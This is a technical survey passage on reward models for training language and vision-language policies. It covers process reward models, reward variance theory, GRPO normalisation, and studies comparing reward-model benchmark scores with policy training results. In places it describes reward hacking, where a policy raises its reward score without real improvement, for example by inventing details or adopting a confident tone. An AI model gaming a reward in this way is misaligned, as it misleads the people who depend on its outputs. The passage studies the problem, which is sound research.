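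To train RelPRM, Gui and colleagues started from VisualPRM and added scenes drawn by a program, which knows where every object is. The program can move a square R so that "E is left of R" becomes false. The sentence stays the same, so the model can respond only to the image. If $z_+$ is the model's raw score for the sentence on the image where it is true and $z_-$ the score where it is false, the loss for the pair is

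$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - (z_+ - z_-)\big).$$

It falls to zero once the true version scores higher by at least 1. The model also learns to keep its score steady when an edit changes nothing relevant to the step.

RelPRM scored 4.2 points higher than VisualPRM on VisualProcessBench and almost 10 points higher on RelProcessBench, which Gui and colleagues built with the same program that labeled RelPRM's training steps. The gain on VisualProcessBench is better evidence because that benchmark's questions and labels come from other sources. Training on the program's step labels alone accounts for only 1.2 of the 4.2 points, so most of that gain depends on the added training methods.

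### Checking the visual facts first

*Grounding the Score* deals with misread images when the model is in use. Its method, explicit visual premise verification (EVPV), has four parts:

1. The policy states which visual fact each step relies on, such as "the radius is 2", or that it relies on none.
2. A separate model reads the image once and lists lengths, angles and relations.
3. A matching function gives each of the policy's $M$ claims a support value $p_j$ from 0 to 1. The reliability of the solution is their geometric mean, $r = \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_j \log(\epsilon + p_j)\big)$, where the small constant $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. One unsupported claim pulls $r$ down sharply.
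4. Step scores run from −1 to 1. For steps that rely on the image, the method multiplies the score by $\alpha(r) = \sigma(\beta(r-\tau))$, where $\tau$ sets the required reliability and $\beta$ the sharpness of the transition. Low reliability moves the score towards 0.

EVPV-PRM scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench, 5.5 points above VisualPRM. Wang, Guan and colleagues also added the method to six general-purpose judges, whose scores rose by 0.7 points (GPT-4o mini) to 6.9 points (Qwen3-VL-235B).

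The paper's description implies that the cut-off is zero. If so, the multiplication in part 4 can't explain these gains, because $\alpha(r)$ is always positive and so never changes a score's sign or the resulting verdict. The improvement for the six judges must then come from the list of visual facts, which Wang, Guan and colleagues also put in the judge's prompt. Their tests on EVPV-PRM support this. Removing the facts lowered its score to 62.1, about VisualPRM's level, and shuffling them lowered it further, to 59.8, so wrong facts did more harm than having none.

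EVPV-PRM scored 48.2, roughly the level of guessing, when it had neither the image nor the facts, so it could not infer the labels from the text of the solutions alone. A model trained without images might do better, as text-only reward models did on preference pairs.

### Whether better step scores select better answers

ViLBench tests only the choice among sampled answers, a task VLRMBench does not include. Three of the papers above compare process reward models on both VisualProcessBench and Best-of-N. Li, Huang and colleagues introduce BetaPRM, which predicts a step's chance of success and how reliable that prediction is. When it selects an answer, it penalises solutions with many uncertain steps. They compare it with a standard process reward model built on the same base.

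| Comparison | Change on VisualProcessBench | Change in Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RelPRM over VisualPRM, 8B policy, N = 8 | +4.2 | +1.5 |
| EVPV-PRM over VisualPRM, 8B policy, N = 8 | +5.5 | +0.3 |
| EVPV-PRM over VisualPRM, 38B policy, N = 8 | +5.5 | +4.5 |
| BetaPRM over standard, InternVL2.5-8B base, N = 16 | −0.6 | +3.4 |
| BetaPRM over standard, InternVL3-14B base, N = 16 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
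| BetaPRM over standard, InternVL3-8B base, N = 16 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| BetaPRM over standard, Qwen2.5-VL-7B base, N = 16 | +0.7 | +2.7 |

Selection and step scores do not improve together. BetaPRM's largest gain in selection came with a slightly lower step score, although tuning the settings of its penalty may have contributed to the gain. EVPV-PRM's lead of 0.3 points is also uncertain. The unweighted average of the six benchmark scores listed in *Grounding the Score* gives a lead of 1.3 points, and EVPV-PRM scored lower than VisualPRM on MathVision and MathVerse.

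This kind of mismatch is expected because macro-F1 applies one cut-off to every question. If a model scores every step on one question 0.2 too high, its macro-F1 may fall, but the error does not change how Best-of-N ranks that question's solutions by average step score.

Large differences in score are more informative than small ones. The four base models that Li, Huang and colleagues used scored between 48 and 52 on VisualProcessBench before training, and selecting with them changed the policy's accuracy by −1.2 to +1.7 points. After standard training they scored between 61 and 62, and selecting with them added 4.6 to 7.8 points. VisualProcessBench scores can distinguish a trained process reward model from an untrained one, but a lead of a few points does not reliably identify the better selector. None of the three papers trains a policy on the step scores, so they do not show whether such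 a lead helps in reinforcement learning.

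## Why an accurate reward model can train a policy badly

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are and on how the reward model scores answers that no benchmark contains. A reward model can therefore rank a benchmark's answers perfectly and still improve a policy very slowly, or push it towards worse answers.

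### Reward variance

Leave aside the drift penalty in the training objective from the first section, and write $V$ for the policy's average score on question $x$. Training moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ along the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y)-V)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

The further an answer scores above the average, the harder this pushes its probability up. If all the answers that the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, every push is weak, even when the scores are in the right order. Razin and colleagues measure the spread with the reward variance:

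$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-V)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

The last expression is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient is at most the square root of the reward variance times a factor that depends only on the policy, so low variance makes the first steps small. Razin and colleagues also prove that the gradient cannot grow quickly afterwards. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the policy's average true quality by $\gamma$. Then

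$$t_\gamma \ \ge\ C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the policy before training. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the drift penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. With $C$ fixed, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold, however accurate the ranking. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and the bound weakens if the network becomes much more responsive during training.

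Two further results apply to a simpler policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it, and another that improves it quickly despite being wrong about almost every pair. The fast one gives a high score to one very good answer and low scores, in the wrong order, to all the rest. With 100 possible answers, it ranks at most 2% of the pairs correctly. Slow and fast reward models exist at almost every level of accuracy, so accuracy is not itself a disadvantage. In Best-of-N, where only the top answer matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

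The other result is that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a question has two very good answers, and each of two reward models gives a high score to only one of them. A policy that often writes the first answer and almost never the second learns quickly from the reward model that favours the first. It learns slowly from the other reward model, which gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy writes. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score for all policies cannot show this difference.

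### Three answers and two reward models

The table shows invented scores for three answers. Model A ranks them correctly but gives them almost equal scores. Model B ranks the two weaker answers in the wrong order, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%.

| Answer | A: score | A: score minus mean | A: GRPO advantage | B: score | B: score minus mean | B: GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.51 | +0.01 | +1.22 | 1.0 | +0.63 | +1.41 |
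| Middle | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.37 | −0.82 |
| Worst | 0.49 | −0.01 | −1.22 | 0.1 | −0.27 | −0.59 |

In plain policy gradient, an answer's training signal is its score minus the mean score, and the best answer's signal is 63 times as large under B as under A. Suppose the answers are truly worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the simple policy above starts by writing each a third of the time. At the start of training, its average quality then rises 45 times as fast under B as under A, despite B's mistake.

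GRPO removes A's disadvantage by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.008 for A and 0.45 for B. The policy then improves about 22% faster under A, as A's better ranking would suggest.

But the division magnifies noise as much as signal. Suppose an irrelevant change of wording adds 0.02 to the middle answer's score. Under A, the three advantages become 0.27, 1.07 and −1.34, so the middle answer gets the strongest push upwards. Under B, the same change moves no advantage by more than about 0.02. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a general version of this effect, in which the error in GRPO's gradient estimate has a floor inversely proportional to the reward variance, all else being equal.

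Whether the division helps therefore depends on how reliable the small gaps are. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) defends the division because it stops questions with widely spread scores from dominating and makes training steadier. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), however, reports that removing it made the policy's answers better and more varied on open-ended tasks with a Bradley-Terry-style reward. Removing it made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses, leaves the division out.

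*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains a policy to recommend lists of items, with a reward equal to the share of people who named the recommended item. If only one list in a group scores above zero, it gets the same advantage whether one person in 40 named the item or all 40 did. The paper treats this magnification of a single vote as a worst case. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but a run on another model with a length control trained normally.

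GRPO also cannot magnify the reward gap between a good answer and a bad one unless it samples both in the same group. If the policy writes a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight answers will not contain one.

*ReDit* (2025) uses the theorems by Razin and colleagues to argue for adding random noise to a checker's discrete rewards, and reports faster training. The theorems don't explain the improvement, because the noise doesn't separate good answers from bad ones, and in plain policy gradient, zero-mean noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

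### Experiments with text policies

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small text model, and used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five reward models on pairs of answers labelled by ArmoRM. The share of answers that came from the policy itself varied from none to all across the five models, and the rest came from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training questions, which keeps the answers to each question in the correct order.

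| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed on half the questions | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

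The experiments used RLOO to train the policy. Like GRPO, RLOO compares answers to the same question, but it does not divide by the standard deviation. The compressed ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and could fall.

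The next table shows how well each property of a reward model predicted the gain in true quality after one epoch. The last column uses the average of the reward variance and the two accuracies.

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
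| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled differently | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, other measure of true quality | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

The strong result for variance comes from the first experiment, where the published rank correlations imply that each row is based on only six reward models. With so few models, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.98. Ranking the five trained reward models for Pythia-2.8B by variance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the policy's answers. The two rankings differ only when the artificially compressed model is included. Razin and colleagues note that the negative correlations for accuracy depend on which reward models they included.

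The results also depend on how the reward models were rescaled. In most of the runs, the researchers scaled each model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 across all questions. A reward variance of 0.63 then means that about 63% of the variance is between answers to the same question and the rest is between questions. But a loss on preference pairs leaves the differences between questions undetermined, as the first section explained, so this scaling can shrink the useful gaps between answers to the same question for an irrelevant reason. When the researchers scaled by the spread within questions instead, accuracy on the policy's answers predicted the gain better than variance did (0.42 against 0.28), although six models are too few to establish which is the better predictor.

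The experiment on different policies used four public reward models. The RewardBench row shows their scores on a text benchmark of preference pairs, and the other rows show the gain in true quality.

| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, RLOO | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RLOO | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
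| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RLOO | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-1B, GRPO | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 0.281 | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

With RLOO, each of the three policies gained most from a different reward model, although two reward models were nearly tied on Pythia-1B. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score. High variance makes a policy change quickly, whether or not the change improves true quality. RM-Gemma-2B was also the least accurate reward model, so on Llama-3.2-1B its score rose by 0.90 while true quality rose by only 0.27.

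Razin and colleagues present their conclusions as applying to GRPO too, but they report GRPO runs only for this comparison, not for the compressed ArmoRM. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the factor of 0.001, so the compressed model should train the policy almost exactly as the original does.

Their RLOO runs sampled two answers per question, and the GRPO runs seem to have done the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores. Training would then use only the order of the policy's answers, which is what accuracy on those answers measures. Yet the two GRM reward models were equally accurate on Pythia-1B's answers (70.0%), and training with one raised true quality about twice as much as training with the other.

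### Mistakes that do no harm

Two equally accurate reward models can make different mistakes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts mistakes by their effect on how fast true quality rises.

| Effect | Mistake | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer scores higher than the best one | The policy can learn to write the bad answer |
| Harmful | A bad answer gets a middling score, above the policy's average | The policy writes it more often than the best answer |
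| Benign | A wrong score lies below the policy's average | The answer is not the best one |
| Benign | An answer gets a wrong score | The policy almost never writes it |
| Beneficial | A mediocre answer gets a low score | The policy writes it more often than the best answer |

The beneficial case follows from how a policy gains probability. In the simplest setting, each answer $y$ has its own logit $z_y$, the number from which the softmax computes its probability, and

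$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big).$$

Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 90% and a bad one 9%, and the true rewards for these answers are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is 0.64. The excellent answer is further above the average than the mediocre one, but the policy writes it so rarely that its logit grows 40 times more slowly (0.0036 against 0.144). The mediocre answer becomes more common and the excellent one even rarer. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer is above the average, and its probability rises from the start.

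Reward variance at the start is 0.04 under the incorrect scores and 0.27 under the true reward, so high initial variance does not guarantee fast training. Under the true reward, the variance collapses later, once the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time.

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long, but only for a single question, exact gradients and answers that share no features. If the mediocre and excellent answers are similar, making one more likely also makes the other more likely, and a low score for the mediocre answer may do harm. Two solutions to a chart question often share most of their steps, so it's uncertain how often such a low score helps in practice.

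Their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B support the mechanism. Each request contained two constraints, and the model was trained using GRPO with one of two rewards. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave one point only if both were satisfied. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while it learned both with the stricter reward. In other cases partial credit worked as well or better.

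### An accuracy score that forgives harmless mistakes

Shang and colleagues also propose harm-aware accuracy. For a question with one chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answers $y_1^-,\dots,y_K^-$, it counts a success if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\big\},$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of answers sampled from the policy. Ordinary accuracy omits $\bar V(x)$. Suppose that a reward model scores a misread chart at 0.2 and a correct answer at 0, and the policy's average is 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts an error, and harm-aware accuracy does not, because training will make the misreading less likely anyway. But it will also make the correct answer less likely, which does harm if no better answer exists. The metric cannot detect this, because a preference pair does not show whether the chosen answer is excellent or merely better than the other.

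Shang and colleagues trained four small text policies with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM's scores as the measure of true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, and GRPO gave similar results. But the correlation between harm-aware accuracy and the gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

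### Answers outside the benchmark

All of these scores depend on which answers the reward model is tested on. The reward model that Razin and colleagues trained without any answers from the policy, Pythia-2.8B, was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback's answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. A benchmark built from UltraFeedback would put it 13 points ahead of the model trained only on the policy's answers, but it is 7 points behind that model on the policy's answers, which are the ones it has to score during training. They found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving.

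Training then widens the mismatch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper on the method's statistics (not Lambert's textbook of the same main title), describes this as a shift from the distribution behind the preference data to one that the optimized policy creates. Suppose that a reward model is right on 90% of ordinary pairs but only 40% of pairs in which one answer has a very confident tone. If such pairs make up 2% of a benchmark, the reward model scores 89%. If it favours the confident tone, the policy will learn to use it, and once such pairs make up half of the total, the same reward model's accuracy falls to 65%.

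This is one cause of over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop working once it becomes a target. It cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found the effect in both reinforcement learning and Best-of-N.

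Random error alone can explain the stalling. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are error. Choosing answers with higher scores still improves quality, but on average quality rises only half as much as the scores do.

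Quality falls only if the reward model's errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn. For example, a reward model might give extra credit for every specific detail, true or not. At first the policy can raise its score by reading images more carefully. Once those gains run out, inventing details is the easier way to score higher. The drift penalty limits this, but it also limits useful changes. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models reached a given level of true quality with less drift.

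### Whether images change the argument

None of these mechanisms is specific to text. The gradient formula holds for any policy that generates words through a softmax, and an image is part of the input $x$. Razin and colleagues add that their analysis doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. But their experiments and those of Shang and colleagues all use text, so they don't show how large the effects are for vision-language models.

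Reward variance could be low among answers that differ only in what they read from the image, because a reward model that makes little use of the image will give them similar scores. In the previous section's triangle example, a calculation error lowered VisualPRM's score by 0.78, while a misread position raised it by 0.04. In plain policy gradient, such scores would push a policy strongly towards correct arithmetic and weakly towards the misreading. In a GRPO group whose answers differed only in the misreading, dividing by the standard deviation would turn the 0.04 gap into a full-sized push towards the misreading.

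## What training runs with text reward models show

Theory shows that an accurate reward model can train a policy badly, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers have to train a policy on each of many reward models and compare the results with the reward models' benchmark scores. Several groups have done this for text. Their experiments come first here because there is less evidence on vision-language models.

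### Ten reward models with known flaws

Such an experiment needs a measure of true quality for millions of answers, too many for people to grade. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses reward models to provide this measure too. It trains ten scalar reward models on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model serves in turn as the reference, whose scores count as true quality, and the other nine serve as imperfect versions of it, which gives 90 pairings. A reward model's accuracy is how often it agrees with the reference on pairs from RewardBench, the text benchmark mentioned in the previous section.

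The outcome is the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieves. Let $J$ be a policy's average score under the reference, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi_r$ the policy optimized for the imperfect reward model and $\pi_*$ the policy optimized for the reference itself. The share is

$$\frac{J(\pi_r) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

If the reference raises the average from 2 to 5 and the imperfect reward model raises it from 2 to 4, the share is two thirds. A negative share means the policy got worse.

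| Accuracy compared with the outcome | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate reward model's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings. It is 1 when they have the same order and 0 when they have no relationship. The value in the last row would be 1 if the most accurate reward model always produced the best policy, and would average about 0.31 if developers picked one of the nine at random. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

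The figures are also less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairings, since all the pairings reuse the same ten reward models. In a later comparison with these reward models and no drift penalty, the Spearman correlation for PPO was 0.48 instead of 0.61. With a moderate penalty, the correlation rose to 0.67, but the policy trained with the most accurate reward model tended to rank lower.

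### Which test pairs forecast training best

Wen and colleagues then changed the test pairs but kept the same policies. They first replaced RewardBench's answers with answers from the starting policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for Best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. Testing on the policy's own answers therefore does not guarantee better predictions, although the small gain for PPO fits the theory.

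The quality of the answers in a pair mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative pairs had a very good answer and a middling one for PPO, but a middling answer and a poor one for Best-of-N. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers than Best-of-N does, so mistakes in scoring good answers matter more.

A reward model's accuracy on mathematics questions predicted fairly well how it would do at selecting mathematics answers, with a Spearman correlation of 0.61. Its correlation with mathematics results after PPO training was only 0.15, lower than the 0.31 for accuracy on safety questions. This gives little support for choosing a reward model for PPO by its reasoning score. Matching the categories may not have helped because training on one kind of question can change how a policy answers another.

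Using five answers per question instead of two slightly raised the correlation between pairwise accuracy and the PPO outcome, from 0.64 to 0.67. But ranking five answers takes more work than comparing two, and when the number of human comparisons was fixed, the extra answers brought no significant advantage for PPO.

### Accuracy and over-optimization

Wen and colleagues also study the previous section's case of normally distributed quality and independent noise, in which only part of a rise in score is real. If the real share is $d$, their assumptions imply

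$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}.$$

When a reward model is 75% accurate, half of any rise in the score it gives is real improvement. The share is about a fifth at 65% accuracy and about nine tenths at 90%. A few points of accuracy would therefore matter a great deal, and two equally accurate reward models would be equally safe to optimize.

The Best-of-N experiments did not follow this curve closely. With one reference, true quality hardly fell for any of the imperfect reward models, however many answers there were to choose from. With another, it eventually fell for nearly all of them, including some about as accurate as those in the first group. Independent noise can't cause such a fall, so these reward models must also have had errors that selection could exploit.

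### RewardBench 2 and a much larger set of reward models

Flipped labels are an artificial flaw, and all ten models had the same architecture. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested a more varied set of reward models. Its benchmark has 1,865 questions in six areas, including mathematics, factuality and safety. In five areas, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

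Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with Best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and each reward model chose one. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of their choices. They deliberately used a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got more of their 16 answers right, which left less room for a reward model's choice to improve accuracy. The correlation may therefore be lower for a policy that seldom fails.

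They then used PPO to train the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. The table groups the results, and its two outcome columns average different sets of tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
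| Tulu-based, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The policy scored 54.1 before training. The nine reward models in the first row differ by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differ by at most 1.2 points. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores, all built on Llama, improved the policy by at most 2.3 points.

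In the published scores, the Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 and the PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three trained on flipped labels. For Best-of-16, leaving out the same three lowers the correlation from 0.92 to 0.66. The benchmark can identify a broken reward model, but developers usually choose among usable ones, and among the 14 usable models here, higher scores were associated with worse policies after PPO.

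Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results of the Llama-based reward models to a difference in lineage from the policy. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but received different training afterwards. On their account, sharing a base model isn't enough, and a reward model should start from the same further-trained version as the policy. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

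The evidence for this comes from three reward models and one policy. A lower drift penalty did not close the gap. Because all the runs trained a Tulu policy, the gap could come from a mismatch in lineage or from some other weakness of the Llama-based reward models. Training a Llama policy on both kinds of reward model would separate the two explanations. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model. This shows what a careful developer could achieve, but it hides any decline after the best checkpoint, so it may make the nine reward models in the first row look more alike than they are.

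Across the same 17 reward models, scores on five text benchmarks or benchmark parts correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98. The Llama-based reward models scored at or near the top on all five, so switching to another benchmark would not have helped.

### Why selection and training give different answers

The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at selecting among the Tulu policy's answers but among the worst at training that policy. Since they could evaluate the answers the policy produced at the start of training, their poor training results must involve something that selection doesn't depend on.

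One candidate is the answers that appear later. Best-of-N can move only a limited distance from the original policy. A standard formula puts the KL divergence at

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 6.2 for 1,280 with natural logarithms. Doubling the number of answers adds at most 0.7. PPO has no such built-in limit. A blind spot that affects one answer in 10,000 will rarely influence a choice among 16, but a policy that finds it can exploit it on every question.

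Training also uses the size of the gaps between scores (the previous section's reward variance), whereas Best-of-N uses only which answer comes first. PPO results also depend on learning rates, stopping points and random variation between runs, which add noise to any correlation. Wen and colleagues found the same difference between training and Best-of-N even though all their reward models shared a lineage with the policy, so lineage can't be the whole explanation.

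### Style and personal taste

Two further benchmarks come with evidence from PPO training. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model prefers correct content to attractive presentation. It includes each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. "Hard accuracy" is the accuracy on comparisons in which the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model overall, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, which is below chance.

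One study compared four reward models that differed only in their preference data, along with a policy trained on each. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat questions produced policies whose ratings depended less on length and formatting. This is plausible, since a policy learns whatever style earns reward, but with only four reward models the pattern could be due to chance.

RM-Bench reports a Pearson correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between its scores and the policies' results on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The p-values imply 12 data points, presumably the four reward models in each of three task groups. If all 12 were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.55 would run from about −0.03 to 0.85, which includes RewardBench's 0.21. The points aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. Liu, Yao and colleagues used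 hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but ordinary same-style accuracy for code, on the grounds that code answers vary little in style. Choosing the measure by task could have inflated the correlation.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers preferences that differ between users. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two generally good answers, but only one meets a particular user's stated needs. The paper compares the benchmark's ranking of six scalar reward models with the results of Best-of-16 and PPO on a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger language model graded the policy's answers against each user's criteria.

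| Spearman correlation over six reward models | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Pairs from PRISM | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Pairs from Chatbot Arena | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The new benchmark does better than the two earlier collections of personalized preferences, but a random ordering of six reward models would reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues call the rankings statistically robust because each accuracy is based on roughly 1,000 pairs per domain. That makes the individual accuracies fairly precise, but the correlation is based on only six reward models. The comparison also favours their benchmark, because its preference pairs and the grades of the trained policies are based on the same user criteria.

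### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

All the reward models in these PPO experiments were scalar, so they gave scores without any reasons to inspect. Judges write out their reasons, and *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses these to look for judges that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In the paper's example, a user describes a presentation that went badly. The judge prefers the right answer because it has a bulleted list, whereas the reason given in the reference explanation is the answer's empathy.

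Google's Gemini-3-Pro compares the judge's reasons with a reference explanation and decides whether they identify the same decisive difference. Write $\hat l_i$ for the judge's verdict on pair $i$, $l_i$ for the correct one, and $v_i = 1$ if the reasons match. The F-Score is

$$\text{F-Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat l_i = l_i \ \text{and}\ v_i = 1\big].$$

It equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of correct verdicts that have sound reasons. It is unrelated to the F1 score used for step labels.

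Lai and colleagues first compared two judges with almost the same accuracy on three text benchmarks.

| | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | F-Score: RRM-32B | F-Score: Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 30.6% | 44.5% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% | 56.0% | 70.2% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 24.5% | 41.1% |

They then trained a Qwen3-8B policy on each judge's verdicts. The reward rose in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy kept improving on outside tests, but with RRM-32B the policy's performance collapsed.

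The judge's reasons matter even though the policy never receives them, plausibly because they reveal which cue the judge relies on. If better answers in a benchmark happen to contain more bulleted lists, a judge that scores lists higher will do well, but the policy can then exploit that cue, as with the confident tone in the previous section. However, a judge can explain a sound decision poorly, or give a convincing explanation that played no part in the decision.

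Two judges are too few to establish a correlation, and these two differ in more than their reasons. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, so lineage could also explain the result. A better-controlled comparison starts from one model and changes only the training. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its F-Score fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reasons were right brought accuracy to 76.3% and the F-Score to 54.0%. They report that judges trained on both verdicts and reasons produced consistently better policies than judges trained on verdicts alone, and that the F-Score predicts training results better than accuracy does.

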